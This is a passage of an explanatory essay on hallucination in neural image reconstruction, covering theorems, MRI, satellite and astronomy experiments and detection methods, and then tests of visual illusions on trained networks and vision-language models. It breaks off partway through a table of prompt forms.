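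Earlier mathematicians had used the same quantity under other names. Gottschling and colleagues extend the result to decoders that return several answers and to almost any measure of distance, so it can also apply to written reports. Suppose a program must write either "the pixels match" or "the pixels differ", and a wrong sentence counts as an error of 1. Whichever sentence it writes, its error is 1 for one of the scenes. An image decoder can compromise by returning an image halfway between the two scenes, but no sentence lies halfway between these two, so the program can compromise only if its designers let it write that it cannot tell.

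A worst case may be rare, so a hospital would also want to know the average error. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) shows that, for a set of known scenes, the best achievable average error again lies between half the average kernel size and the full size. In its simplest version, the average kernel size comes from taking each scene's average distance from the others that share its measurement, then averaging over the whole set. With nineteen copies of (5,5) and one of (10,0), it is 0.71. Always answering (5,5) gives an average error of 0.35, exactly half of that, so no decoder can do better on average. But the same decoder has a worst-case error of 7.07 because it gets (10,0) completely wrong, and someone who saw only the average would not know this.

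### Why the realistic answer can be the riskier one

Gottschling and colleagues also identify the decoder with the smallest worst-case error. For each measurement, it returns the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest member of the feasible set. For the two pixels, that point is (7.5, 2.5), a scene that never occurs.

| Answer to a reading of 5 | Error if the scene is (5,5) | Error if the scene is (10,0) | Does such a scene occur? |
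|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 0 | 7.07 | Yes |
| (10,0) | 7.07 | 0 | Yes |
| (7.5, 2.5), the midpoint | 3.54 | 3.54 | No |
| (5.25, 4.75), the average weighted 95 to 5 | 0.35 | 6.72 | No |

All four answers pass the consistency check. The midpoint's worst-case error equals the lower bound, which is half the kernel size of 7.07. A decoder that must return a realistic scene cannot return the midpoint, so its worst-case error is 7.07. If the two scenes are equally common, this requirement also doubles the average squared error, from 12.5 to 25.

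In a photograph, a compromise of this kind looks like blur. Blur is unattractive, but viewers can take it as a sign that the data did not determine what was there. They get no such sign from a sharp picture of one candidate. Iagaru and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli demonstrated a general trade-off between how natural a reconstruction looks and how closely it matches the original. They take this to suggest that pursuing visual quality increases the risk of hallucination. The two-pixel case is consistent with this, although a blurred image can also mislead someone who mistakes the blur for a property of the object.

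A model can also return several sharp answers. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise from a random start, can reconstruct the same measurement many times, and some researchers treat places where the results disagree as uncertain. This works well for the two pixels in the training world, where about one result in twenty would be (10,0). In a world where the two scenes are equally common, the proportion would still be one in twenty, because it comes from the prior. Iagaru and colleagues also warn that real generators may produce images outside the true range of scenes, making a hallucination look like a confident finding.

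### When a decoder must add a false detail

The kernel size bounds errors of every kind, including blur, so Iagaru and colleagues defined hallucination separately. Their definition starts with a true scene *x* and a detail that is absent from it but could be added with the scene still realistic. Given measurements of *x*, the decoder hallucinates the detail at a user-chosen size η if its answers are within η of the scene with the detail and at least η from the true scene. This must hold across a specified set of noise values, and for at least one of them the answer must include the scene with the detail exactly. For example, when the two-pixel decoder receives a 5 from (10,0) and returns (5,5), the false detail is (−5, +5), because the decoder has taken 5 from the left pixel and added 5 to the right.

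Iagaru and colleagues prove that if the noise is always smaller than ε, a decoder whose answers pass the consistency check can hallucinate only details that change the noiseless measurement by at most 2ε. The factor of two arises because noise can raise the reading of one scene and lower the reading of the other. Suppose the noise in the two-pixel sensor is always below 0.5. The scene (10,1) averages 5.5 and (5,5) averages 5, so a reading of 5.25 fits both, and a consistent decoder could return either. It could not confuse (5,5) with (10,3), which averages 6.5, because their averages differ by more than 1. A consistent decoder that returns only realistic scenes also cannot hallucinate a detail larger than the kernel size.

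Their main theorem gives the exact conditions under which a decoder hallucinates a detail. It applies to a consistent decoder with realistic answers, when η is at most half the size of the detail. Such a decoder hallucinates the detail on the true scene if and only if it is too accurate on the scene that really contains it, meaning that it reproduces that other scene perfectly for at least one of the relevant noise values and stays within η of it for all of them. The two-pixel decoder fails on (10,0) because it is perfect on (5,5). Someone who knows that both scenes are possible can establish this failure by testing the decoder on (5,5) alone.

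The theorem builds on *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025), which showed that a method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer its details to another. That paper also proves that a method that performs too well on two or more images can either hallucinate or become unstable. For example, if a sensor reads only the average of two values, the scenes (5, 5) and (10.2, 0) produce readings of 5 and 5.1. A decoder that gets both right must change its answer by about 7.2 when the reading rises by 0.1, so a little noise is enough to make it return the wrong scene. According to *The Troublesome Kernel*, standard training may encourage both hallucination and instability, which is plausible because training rewards accuracy on each example separately.

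Making the decoder steadier does not solve the problem. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a decoder with realistic answers must hallucinate some detail on some scene in the feasible set if either of two conditions holds:

- It is too stable, meaning that its answers stay within η of one scene however the noise shifts the measurement.
- It is consistent and its answers to the measurement are concentrated, meaning that they lie within η of one another.

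In both cases η can be any size below half the width of the feasible set. The consistent decoder's answer is realistic and agrees with the data, so it belongs to the feasible set. Some other member of that set lies at least half the set's width away, and if that member is the true scene, the difference between it and the decoder's answer is a false detail. A stable decoder might return (5,5) for every reading between 4.5 and 5.5. With noise below 0.5, it would then reconstruct a true (10,0) as (5,5) every time. Engineers often add noise to training data to make a decoder more stable, but Iagaru and colleagues conclude that this does not protect against hallucination.

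A decoder that returns a single image meets the requirement for concentrated answers, since one image has no spread. If the image is also realistic and consistent with the data, and the feasible set contains more than one scene, the theorem applies. Engineers and users want a decoder's output to have these properties. A decoder can escape the second condition by returning a wide range of candidates, returning scenes that could not exist, or contradicting its data, and most users would accept only the first. In these papers, a wide range of candidates still counts against the decoder, because the error of a set of answers is the error of its worst member. A decoder that returned both (5,5) and (10,0) would have an error of 7.07 whichever scene was true, although a careful user might prefer that reply to any other.

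When Iagaru and colleagues call the unavoidable details small, they mean small compared with the feasible set. If the scenes that fit a brain scan include one with a tumour and one without, the tumour could be a "small" detail. Size also depends on how one measures it. If the two pixels are part of an image of a million pixels, confusing (10,0) with (5,5) produces a root-mean-square error of about 0.007, which seems negligible. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure distance within a chosen region of the image and leave it to experts in each field to decide what size of error matters.

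Under stated conditions, these theorems prove Gregory's claim about imperfect solutions, but they do not support "riddled by illusions". They show that the decoder will get at least one scene wrong. How often that scene occurs depends on the environment, and in the two-pixel example it could be 5 per cent of the time, 50 per cent or never. *The Troublesome Kernel* argues that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events, but calculating an error rate for a particular hospital would still require knowing which patients come to it.

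### Adding a second sensor

Because the bounds hold for every decoder, Iagaru and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid these details is to change the problem so that the feasible sets shrink. In the two-pixel example, an added sensor that reads the left pixel exactly would return 5 for one scene and 10 for the other. The feasible set would then have one member, and the kernel size would fall to zero.

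The new sensor has to measure something different. Ten more copies of the averaging sensor would help cancel noise, but they would all have the same null space, so (5,5) and (10,0) would remain indistinguishable. For the same reason, when one system checks another that shares its camera, or uses the same kind of camera in the same place, the two can agree perfectly about something their cameras don't measure.

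An imperfect second sensor can leave the worst case unchanged and still help on average. Suppose it reads the left pixel with an error that is equally likely to be anything between −3 and 3. The scene (5,5) gives readings from 2 to 8, and (10,0) gives readings from 7 to 13. A reading between 7 and 8 fits both scenes, so the worst-case kernel size is still 7.07. But only one reading in six falls in that range, and the other five identify the scene. Both scenes are equally likely to produce a reading in the overlap, so the system has to rely on its prior again there.

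Better sensors can permanently solve the problem when the question is fixed. Gregory's claim in "A Look at Biological and Machine Perception" that they only postpone it is too pessimistic for such questions. If the question is only whether the two pixels match, one accurate reading of the left pixel, together with the average, answers it, and a wrong prior can no longer cause an error.

His claim is more convincing if the questions change as the sensors improve. Each pixel is an average over a patch of the world. Once a machine can measure both pixels, its users will probably want to know what is inside each patch, and an "8" could come from a uniform patch or a mixture of very bright and very dark points. This finer question has the same kind of null space as the original one. Some questions also concern things that no camera measures directly. Gregory's own example is whether an object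 is food or poison, and a sharper image of a mushroom may still fit both.

So better sensors can solve the problem for a particular task, but no finite set of sensors solves it for every question somebody might later ask. This limit is less serious for a machine that inspects one type of weld, which has to answer only a few questions that rarely change, than for Gregory's probe, which has to report on whatever it finds.

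### Bounds estimated from known scenes

The theorems assume that the set of realistic scenes is known. Nobody has a complete list of possible brains or landscapes, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the width of a feasible set from a library of known scenes. Their algorithm applies the forward model to every scene in the library, keeps those whose predicted measurement matches the new one to within the noise, and finds the two that are farthest apart. A person can then judge whether the difference between them matters. The procedure does not use the decoder, so it meets part of the requirement for verification set out earlier. A radiologist can learn from it that two different brains fit the same data, but not which of them is the patient's.

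The estimated width approaches the true width from below as the library grows. Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, but errors may exceed the full estimate. For example, if the library contains (5,5) but not (10,0), the estimated width for a reading of 5 is zero and the problem appears well-posed.

Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if every region of the realistic set has some chance of appearing in the library. They satisfy this condition by removing from the realistic set any region that has no chance of appearing. This is mathematically reasonable, and it may be harmless for a hospital whose future patients resemble its past ones. In an unfamiliar environment, the removed scenes could be the ones the machine encounters. The estimate can also exaggerate the ambiguity, as it does when the library contains (10,0) but the new environment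 has no such scenes. Half the estimate is then no longer a valid lower bound there.

A second method tests whether the decoder could have missed a particular detail in a finished reconstruction, such as a cyst at a certain spot. It works only when the forward model is known and linear. The user takes the detail from another image, removes the part that the sensor would have registered, and adds the rest to the reconstruction, so the altered image still fits the data. If the altered image looks realistic and differs from the reconstruction in a way that matters, the data cannot rule the detail out. If it looks wrong, the decoder could not have missed that detail.

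In the two-pixel world, suppose the system has answered (5, 5) and the user tests whether the scene could contain a bright spot that adds 10 to the left pixel. The sensor cannot register the (5, −5) part of (10, 0). Adding that part to the system's answer gives (10, 0), a scene that does occur, so the user has found the ambiguity. If the user instead tries a spot that adds only 5, the result is (7.5, 2.5), which never occurs. The user would rightly reject that spot but miss the real alternative, (10, 0). A negative result therefore rules out only the detail the user tried.

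Both methods also need someone who can recognise a realistic scene, as a radiologist can with brain images. On Gregory's planet nobody could say whether a doctored landscape looked natural, and software is not yet a reliable substitute. Iagaru and colleagues note that how to guarantee, in general, the detection of images outside the familiar range is still an open problem.

The forward model can also fail in a new environment. If dust on the left half of the two-pixel sensor made its reading weight the right pixel more heavily, the machine would still interpret that reading as a plain average. The consistency check would use the same incorrect rule, so it could accept a false scene and reject the true one.

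The user can detect some changes of environment. If every scene in the library averages 5 and the sensor reads 9, no known scene matches and the algorithm stops without a verdict, so the user at least learns that something is new. But if the library holds only (5,5) and (10,0) becomes common in the environment, the sensor still reads 5 and the algorithm again finds no ambiguity.

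## Experiments in which reconstructed images are compared with the truth

The theorems don't establish how often a decoder makes mistakes in practice or whether those mistakes would matter. To find out, researchers usually measure something fully and keep the resulting image as the ground truth. They then discard part of the measurement, have a trained network fill the gap, and compare its output with the image they kept. The network never receives the discarded part, so a detail that appears in its output but not in the original must have come from its prior or from noise.

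### Digits the network had never seen

Iagaru and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on handwritten digits, where anyone can judge the result. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. They blurred each image and shrank it from 784 pixels (28 by 28) to 144 (12 by 12). They trained three networks of the same kind to restore the originals, one from clean shrunken images, one from images with noise of size 0.3, and one from images with noise of size 0.6. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data for all three. They then inspected each network's reconstructions of the first 100 test images by eye.

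The network trained on clean images restored the 100 images almost perfectly and hallucinated on none of them. It was accurate even on the 1s, 3s and 4s. The network trained with noise of 0.3 hallucinated on some of the images, and the one trained with noise of 0.6 did so more often and more severely. In one case it turned a 4 into a 9. Some outputs were hard to classify, and the paper labels two of its examples "ambiguous".

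No two images in MNIST shrink to the same 144 numbers, although the null space has at least 640 dimensions (784 − 144) and a great many other pictures would match any given image once shrunk. For this set of scenes the kernel size is therefore zero, and each feasible set contains a single image. Gregory's first assumption is false here, even though the sensor is crude. This explains why the right answer was available for an unseen 4, but not how the clean network found it. Presumably the network had learned to sharpen pen strokes in general rather than to recognise a digit and redraw it.

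Noise makes the digits ambiguous again. If the noise can be as large as 0.3, two digits can be confused when their shrunken versions are less than 0.6 apart, and the closest pairs in MNIST are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. A person looking at the blurred digit might not notice the noise, because it is tiny compared with the image's overall brightness.

Iagaru and colleagues found that the false 9 passed the consistency check. When they shrank it, added fifty different samples of noise and fed the results back to the network, the network restored an accurate 9 each time. Their theorem describes this pattern, in which a decoder fails on one scene because it is so accurate on another that fits the same data.

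The experiment also connects two of Gregory's assumptions that he treated separately. The clean network's prior lacked three of the ten digits, but this did no visible harm because the data were enough to determine the image. Missing experience became dangerous only once the data were ambiguous. All three networks lacked the same digits, so we can't tell how many of the noisy networks' mistakes they would have made even after training on the full set.

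### Brain scans

The fastMRI challenge, a public competition, applied the same design to real patients' scans. Its organisers gave the teams raw MRI data with part of each measurement removed and held back the full scans for comparison. Iagaru and colleagues note that hallucinations appeared even among the highest-ranked entries in the 2020 round. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as false brain structures. Reconstructions can also omit real features as well as add false ones. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces two reconstructions from earlier work, one of a brain with an extra groove in its surface and one of a knee that had lost the evidence of a torn meniscus.

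The 2020 entries are old by the standards of the field, but a fast scan can lose some details whatever network processes it. Iagaru and colleagues investigated which ones, using fastMRI brain data and a mask that simulates a scan eight times faster than normal. They used the detail-pasting method described earlier, which alters a scan while leaving its measurement nearly unchanged, to add blood vessels to one scan, remove them from another, replace a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities) in a third, and insert a cyst near the pineal gland in a fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic. A standard reconstruction network, a U-Net, produced almost the same image from each altered scan as from the original, with no trace of the change, so a patient who really had that cyst would have received an image that didn't show it.

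A fifth attempt used a larger abnormality, which the data set labels a "mass". Unlike in the earlier attempts, the measurement captured much of it. After the researchers removed that part, the remainder looked so unlike the original mass that they could not say whether the altered scan was realistic. At this speed, the scanner can miss the cyst, but a reconstruction that fits the data could not invent or erase the mass in its original form. The researchers chose these individual examples, so they show what the scanner can miss but not how often it does.

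Measuring how often reconstruction errors occur requires many patients. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a network-based reconstruction method for MRI. The two scans with false marks in the temporal lobes, described near the start, come from that study. The accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5 per cent of cases, and their quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7 per cent of sequences. However, they showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly. Artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8 per cent, commonly in the brainstem and the deep grey matter.

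Iagaru and colleagues read too much into the 84.8 per cent when they cite it as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The figure counts sequences with any new artefact, a term that covers hallucinations but also streaks and bands that a radiologist would recognise as faults rather than mistake for disease. The study also compared two separate scans of each patient, so movement between them could account for some of the differences. The fastMRI design rules this out because the sparse data and the ground truth come from the same scan.

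*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, a study led by Lyo, reported more reassuring results. Raters compared conventional and network-reconstructed scans from routine neurological examinations. They had no significant preference with regard to artefacts, although the network's images had a distinctive vertical banding. The study found no clear case in which the faster method had hidden a disease. But the raters agreed poorly with one another on image quality, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lyo and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods are equivalent in practice, but it could also mean that the ratings were too noisy to reveal a difference. Preference is also weak evidence of accuracy, since people may well prefer a sharp image with a false detail.

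Differences in scan speed probably explain part of the disagreement between such studies. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, lists invented and disappearing lesions as possible at very high acceleration. This is mathematically expected, because each skipped measurement can only enlarge the set of images that fit the data.

### Houses and galaxies

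The sharpest bands of the Sentinel-2 satellites record the ground at 10 metres per pixel. Iagaru and colleagues tested a diffusion model that sharpens these images to 2.5 metres per pixel, so it must produce sixteen pixels from each measured one. Their ground truth was 179 images at 2.5 metres, from which they computed the coarse versions.

The detail-pasting method again showed which details could be determined from the data and which could not. In one image, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with buildings that were not. The coarse image hardly changed, so no decoder could tell from it which state the buildings were in. In another, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the method only blurred them because the houses had left a clear mark on the coarse image. A user can therefore trust a consistent decoder about whether those houses exist, but needs another source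 to learn the condition of the buildings, which an aid agency might want to know after an earthquake.

They also measured how large the model's errors were. They cut the images into more than 160,000 small patches and, for each coarse patch, found the two known fine patches that fitted it but differed most from each other. The model's worst error was about as small as the theory allows. That suggests it was returning something near the middle of the feasible set, which looks blurred, rather than one sharp candidate. The MRI network did less well. In 1,686 pairs of brain scans that differed only in a ventricle, its worst error was of the same order as the theoretical minimum but rarely reached it, and its reconstruction usually matched neither scan.

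In astronomy, *CHEM* tested networks that remove blur from images of galaxies, using data from the CANDELS survey. One of them, a U-Net, produced plausible structures that were absent from the ground truth. *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors* (2023), a workshop paper by Sampson and Melchior, explains that astronomers want better measurements from poor data, but a network can make the data look better while biasing the results towards features that were common in its training set. An unusual galaxy might come out looking ordinary. This is close to Gregory's probe, since nobody can go and look at the galaxy, though astronomers can still check the image if a better telescope observes the same patch of sky.

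One earlier method measured errors in a reconstructed image by counting the objects that a detection program found more than five pixels from any object in the true image. *CHEM* argues that this method ignores shape and texture, so a galaxy in the right place with an invented spiral arm would count as correct.

### Scores that average over the whole image

Medical imaging has a similar problem with its standard quality scores, which compare a reconstruction with the ground truth over the whole image. Buğday and colleagues tested whether three of these scores could detect hallucinations. To produce hallucinations, they wrote a program that searches for a tiny, noise-like change to the raw MRI data that makes the network draw a short white line in the middle of the scan. The program almost always succeeded, on both knee and brain scans and with two different networks. The scores for reconstructions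 with false lines overlapped almost completely with the scores for reliable ones, because a short line, like the two wrong pixels in a million, barely affects an average over the whole image.

The experiment by Buğday and colleagues shows that a hospital could not rely on a good average score to rule out a false detail. It doesn't establish their conclusion that such hallucinations could easily arise from ordinary noise, because the program used 150 rounds of optimisation to find each change, and random noise would have to produce a similar one by chance.

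Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration but don't write on its behalf, compare small patches instead. In one example, they shrank an abdominal CT scan by a factor of four and used a network to enlarge it again. The network turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and added something resembling a plaque. Both changes looked natural, and only a careful comparison with the original revealed them.

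Their method, sFRC, slides a small window across the reconstruction and the reference image and compares the two patches one spatial frequency at a time. Low frequencies carry the blurred outline of a patch, and high ones carry edges and noise. For each ring $q_i$ of similar frequencies, it computes a correlation between the Fourier transforms $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ of the two patches:

$$\text{FRC}(q_i)=\frac{\sum_{q\in q_i}\hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q\in q_i}|\hat f_1(q)|^2\;\sum_{q\in q_i}|\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

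The star marks the complex conjugate. A value near 1 means that the patches match at that scale, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. The lowest frequencies nearly always match, because even a very sparse measurement records them. The highest frequencies rarely match, even between two full scans of the same object, because noise dominates them. Hallucinations show up at the frequencies in between, so the method finds where the correlation drops below a set level and flags the patch if this happens at too low a frequency.

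Kc and colleagues set the threshold for how early is too early using either false features that experts had already marked or imaging theory. A stricter threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. They report that sFRC detected false features in CT and that its results in MRI agreed with maps of hallucinations calculated from theory. It also found hallucinations in the output of a conventional method that uses no neural network, so the problem isn't limited to learned systems.

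Because sFRC needs a reference image for every patch, it is for testing a system before anyone uses it. Testers can also use it to study what happens when conditions change, if they can get full scans under the new conditions. Kc and colleagues used it to compare hallucination rates on familiar and unfamiliar data. But they warn that the band of frequencies to examine depends on the imaging problem. With a much sparser scan, the false details may move to lower frequencies, and a threshold tuned for the old scanner could miss them.

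### Margins of error from known cases

*CHEM* uses a technique called conformal calibration to attach a margin of error to each detail in a reconstructed image. This is a step towards warning users of possible errors when they don't have the true image for comparison.

The procedure starts by breaking the network's output into wavelets, which are small patterns that each have a position, a size and an orientation. Each wavelet gets a provisional margin. The researchers then take a set of calibration images for which they know the truth and work out how far they would have to stretch the margin on each one to reach the true value. Suppose there are 99 such images and the target is a margin that contains the truth 90 per cent of the time. They sort the 99 stretching factors and use the 90th smallest. In general, with *N* calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the chance that the truth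 falls outside the margin on a new image satisfies

$$\alpha-\frac{1}{N+1}\le P(\text{outside})\le\alpha$$

which for these numbers means between 9 and 10 per cent. The attraction is that nobody has to describe the distribution of galaxies or trust the network's own estimate of its confidence. The new image only has to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, independently of them.

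*CHEM* then scores a network by how far, on average, the truth lies outside these margins, so the score also requires ground truth. On galaxies and ordinary photographs, the paper found a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. It also found that networks with similar accuracy could hallucinate to different degrees, so a buyer has reason to ask for both figures. *Looks Too Good To Be True* argues that there is a related trade-off between how natural a restored image looks and how uncertain its content is.

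Suppose the engineers calibrate the two-pixel sensor's system where 95 per cent of scenes are (5,5). Its usual answer of 5 for the left pixel is then exactly right 95 per cent of the time, so it can report "5, plus or minus 0" and still meet a 90 per cent guarantee. That margin is wrong for every (10,0), but the guarantee permits these errors, even if (10,0) is a tumour and the margin is wrong for every patient who has one.

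If the system moves to a place where the two scenes are equally common, the margin stays at zero, and neither it nor the system's stated confidence reflects the change. Fresh calibration images from the new place would fix the problem, but collecting them requires knowing the true scenes there.

### Maps of uncertainty

Researchers can sample repeatedly from a diffusion model without knowing the ground truth. They usually map the variance of each pixel across the results and treat bright areas as suspect.

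In a small test of repeated sampling within the satellite experiment, Iagaru and colleagues treated an image with a pasted detail as the true scene, computed its coarse version and generated eleven reconstructions. In one case, they kept for analysis seven that were close to the original, unaltered image and therefore wrong about the detail. More generally, they point out that the reconstructions can contain a variety of details, all of which differ from the true scene. A map made from such a set would correctly mark the area as uncertain, but a user who assumed that one of the eleven must be right would be mistaken. If the model repeated the same error each time, the map would show no uncertainty there.

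The maps are most useful for comparing parts of one image under familiar conditions. Their values need testing against known cases before anyone reads them as probabilities.

*Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors* describes a kind of map that takes less computation because it doesn't require repeated sampling. At each point in the image, the method calculates the Fisher information, a measure of how tightly something constrains a value, for both the measurement and the learned prior. Where the measurement contributes little, the prior mostly determines the reconstruction and the region is prone to hallucination. The map shows where the reconstruction depends on the prior, but not whether it is correct there. In an unfamiliar environment, knowing where it depends on the prior may be more useful, because the user can distrust all of those regions without first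 finding out which are wrong. The method assumes that the forward model is still correct.

*CHEM* mentions another approach, in which a language model scores the reconstruction from 1 to 5 for hallucinations. The scores correlated well with the judgements of eleven people, but *CHEM* objects that the language model may hallucinate too.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

The errors Gregory had in mind come from applying old knowledge to new situations, so the natural defence seems to be detecting unfamiliar inputs, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. The existing guarantees that Iagaru and colleagues cite cover only particular network designs, inputs or types of problem.

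Their digit experiment did not test such alarms, but it suggests two ways in which one could mislead. Every 4 was unfamiliar to the network trained on clean images, yet the network restored them. An alarm that worked perfectly would have led the user to discard good results. The noisy case is worse. A blurred 4 could lie so close to a blurred 9 that noise accounted for the difference. A detector that examines only the input would find something that looks like a familiar digit and raise no alarm, and the output, a well-formed 9, would look familiar too. Inspection can show whether the measurement looks new, but not whether the scene is new.

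Real images raise a further problem because they almost never repeat. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices for two with measurements so alike that noise could explain the difference, and found none. A detector that flagged every scan it had not seen before would therefore have flagged every patient's. For satellite images, they searched instead for small patches, which do recur but lack their surroundings. One search returned farmland as a candidate for a spot in the middle of a forest. The farmland fitted the coarse data, but anyone looking at the whole image would have thought it unlikely.

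### Where the truth comes from

Every test of a warning signal in these studies relied on somebody knowing the answer. *HalluGen* describes this as circular, because researchers need images with the hallucinations already marked to evaluate a hallucination detector, and marking them is expensive and subjective. The project instead used a diffusion model to insert false details of a chosen type, place and severity into brain scans, making 4,350 labelled images from 1,450 originals. The false details were substantial enough that when a program outlined anatomical structures in the altered images, the overlap with the correct outlines fell from 0.86 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers can use these images to measure how many errors a detector catches, at least among the kinds the model was told to make, though a reconstruction network in a hospital may make other kinds.

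The ground truth in these experiments is also an image, with limited detail. A satellite picture at 2.5-metre resolution cannot show whether a network is right about something half a metre across. The sparse data are also often cleaner than real data. Researchers computed the coarse satellite images with a formula, so the decoder's forward model was exactly right, which it might not be with haze in the air or an ageing camera. If anything, the tests therefore overstate how well the networks would perform on real data.

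A radiologist reading an accelerated scan has no complete measurement to compare it with, since having one would make the network's version unnecessary. The radiologist cannot determine from these experiments' error rates, or from the rate in a hospital's few repeated scans, whether the grey spot on this particular scan is real. Some of the staff at the hospital in Lyo's study compromise by using the network for some sequences and scanning the conventional way for others. The conventional sequences give them a second view of the same patient that does not depend on the network, but each one uses up some of the time the network saved.

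## Visual illusion tests on trained networks

The reconstruction experiments needed a complete measurement to compare with the network's output. With an illusion figure, the correct answer is already known, because whoever draws two equal lines knows that they are equal. Researchers have used such figures to study Gregory's title question in trained networks. The networks do have illusions, though not always the same ones as people, and some of the answers that look like illusions have a different cause.

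### Networks that had read nothing

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) ran one of the best-known early tests, reported in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*. They used PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frames of a video. Each layer predicts its next input and passes on only the error, a design based on a theory of how the cerebral cortex works. They trained it on about five hours of video from cap-mounted cameras worn by visitors to Disney World in Florida. Then they gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes, a still picture of patterned rings that most people see turning.

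After 20 identical frames, the accurate prediction is another identical frame, but PredNet's predictions contained a rotation in the same direction that people report. For a control picture with the same shapes and sequence of colours, which looks still to people, the predictions contained only slight movement and no rotation.

The effect was small. In a version with four rings, points moved an average of 0.081 pixels between consecutive predicted frames, compared with 0.013 in the control. All four rings also turned at once in PredNet's predictions, whereas people don't see a ring turn while they attend to it. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, later tested 1,500 photographs, paintings and illusion figures, and the networks again separated a group of illusion images from the rest.

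PredNet seems to fit Gregory's account, since a rule learned from moving scenes fails on a still one. But *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) derives the same illusion from an array of standard motion detectors with a simple nonlinearity, such as saturation, in their outputs. The model has no free parameters. People may therefore see the snakes turn because of how their eyes and brains register motion, without using stored knowledge of the world. PredNet, however, had to learn the illusion. It predicted the rotation of a real propeller after training on about 40,000 frames but produced rotation from the snakes only after about 400,000.

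*Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2018) tested much simpler networks, which apply small learned filters across an image. One removed noise from photographs, one removed blur, and one corrected for the colour of the lighting. A network that removes noise must estimate each pixel partly from its neighbours, because the pixel's own value is unreliable. This reduces the error in an ordinary photograph, but in a clean drawing it can alter values that were already correct.

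The researchers used five brightness figures. Four contain identical grey patches that look unequal to people because of their surroundings. The noise-removing network shifted the patches in the direction people perceive in all four. The other two networks did so in three, but both shifted the patches the opposite way in the Dungeon figure. Only the blur-removing network reproduced the illusion in the fifth figure, where people see light and dark lines at the borders between uniform bands of grey.

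Small design changes could also reverse the result. Shrinking the patches from four pixels to three reversed the effect in a noise-removing network with larger filters, and adding layers that pool neighbouring values reversed it in a deeper version of the network. Making the pattern finer usually strengthens such illusions in people, but it weakened them in the network.

In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) suggested that simple illusions of brightness and colour arise in any system that does basic visual work on natural scenes. Gregory had similarly expected in 1968 that efficiently designed seeing machines would have illusions like ours. A few networks are limited evidence for a claim about any system, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues warn that the networks' responses may differ significantly from people's.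 The results support the expectation that a network doing such work will have illusions, but an engineer could not have predicted from human sight which way the Dungeon patches would shift.

### Models trained on text about the figures

None of those networks was trained on text about illusions, but vision-language models are trained on many explanations of the famous figures. When such a model answers that the top line of a Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, the answer may be based on the lines in the image or on text about that figure in its training data.

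Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, separated these possibilities by drawing pictures that resemble ten famous illusions but contain no trick. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really is much longer than the other. His version of the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, is an ordinary duck. He tested eight models. The three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the trick-free pictures as illusions. When Ullman added the words "In the following visual illusion" to the question, they treated all or nearly all of the trick-free pictures as illusions.

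That phrase was false for the harmless pictures, and a trusting person might also have accepted it. But the models also made the mistake without it, even for some plain control images that Ullman included only to check basic competence. He scored the answers himself and did not test people, since he considered the right answers obvious.

*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) added 52 human participants and fixed answer options. Each picture came with two questions, one about how it appeared and one about how it actually was. GPT-4o answered both correctly for 75.0 per cent of genuine illusions, compared with 62.5 per cent for people's most common answers. The researchers then showed GPT-4o fakes that matched the illusions it had got right, but in which the difference that people see is real. It answered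 both questions correctly for only 14.3 per cent of these fakes. Usually it answered correctly that one circle appeared bigger, but wrongly that the two were the same size. People's most common answers were right for every fake.

Claude 3.5 fell from 60.7 per cent to zero. But it did nearly as badly on the fakes after the researchers removed the surrounding shapes that make them resemble an illusion, so recognising a famous figure cannot explain all its mistakes. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may also have a general tendency to call two similar shapes the same.

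### Twenty-five illusions and eight ways of asking

In October 2026, Watanabe tested two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a much larger set of pictures. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) uses new drawings of 25 illusions, each in three versions. In the normal Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the top line might have the splayed fins that make it look longer. In the reversed version the bottom line has them, and in the control neither does. Each version has four renderings with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

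Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways.

| Form of question | Content of the prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is slightly longer; which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | Do not be fooled by appearances; which looks longer? |
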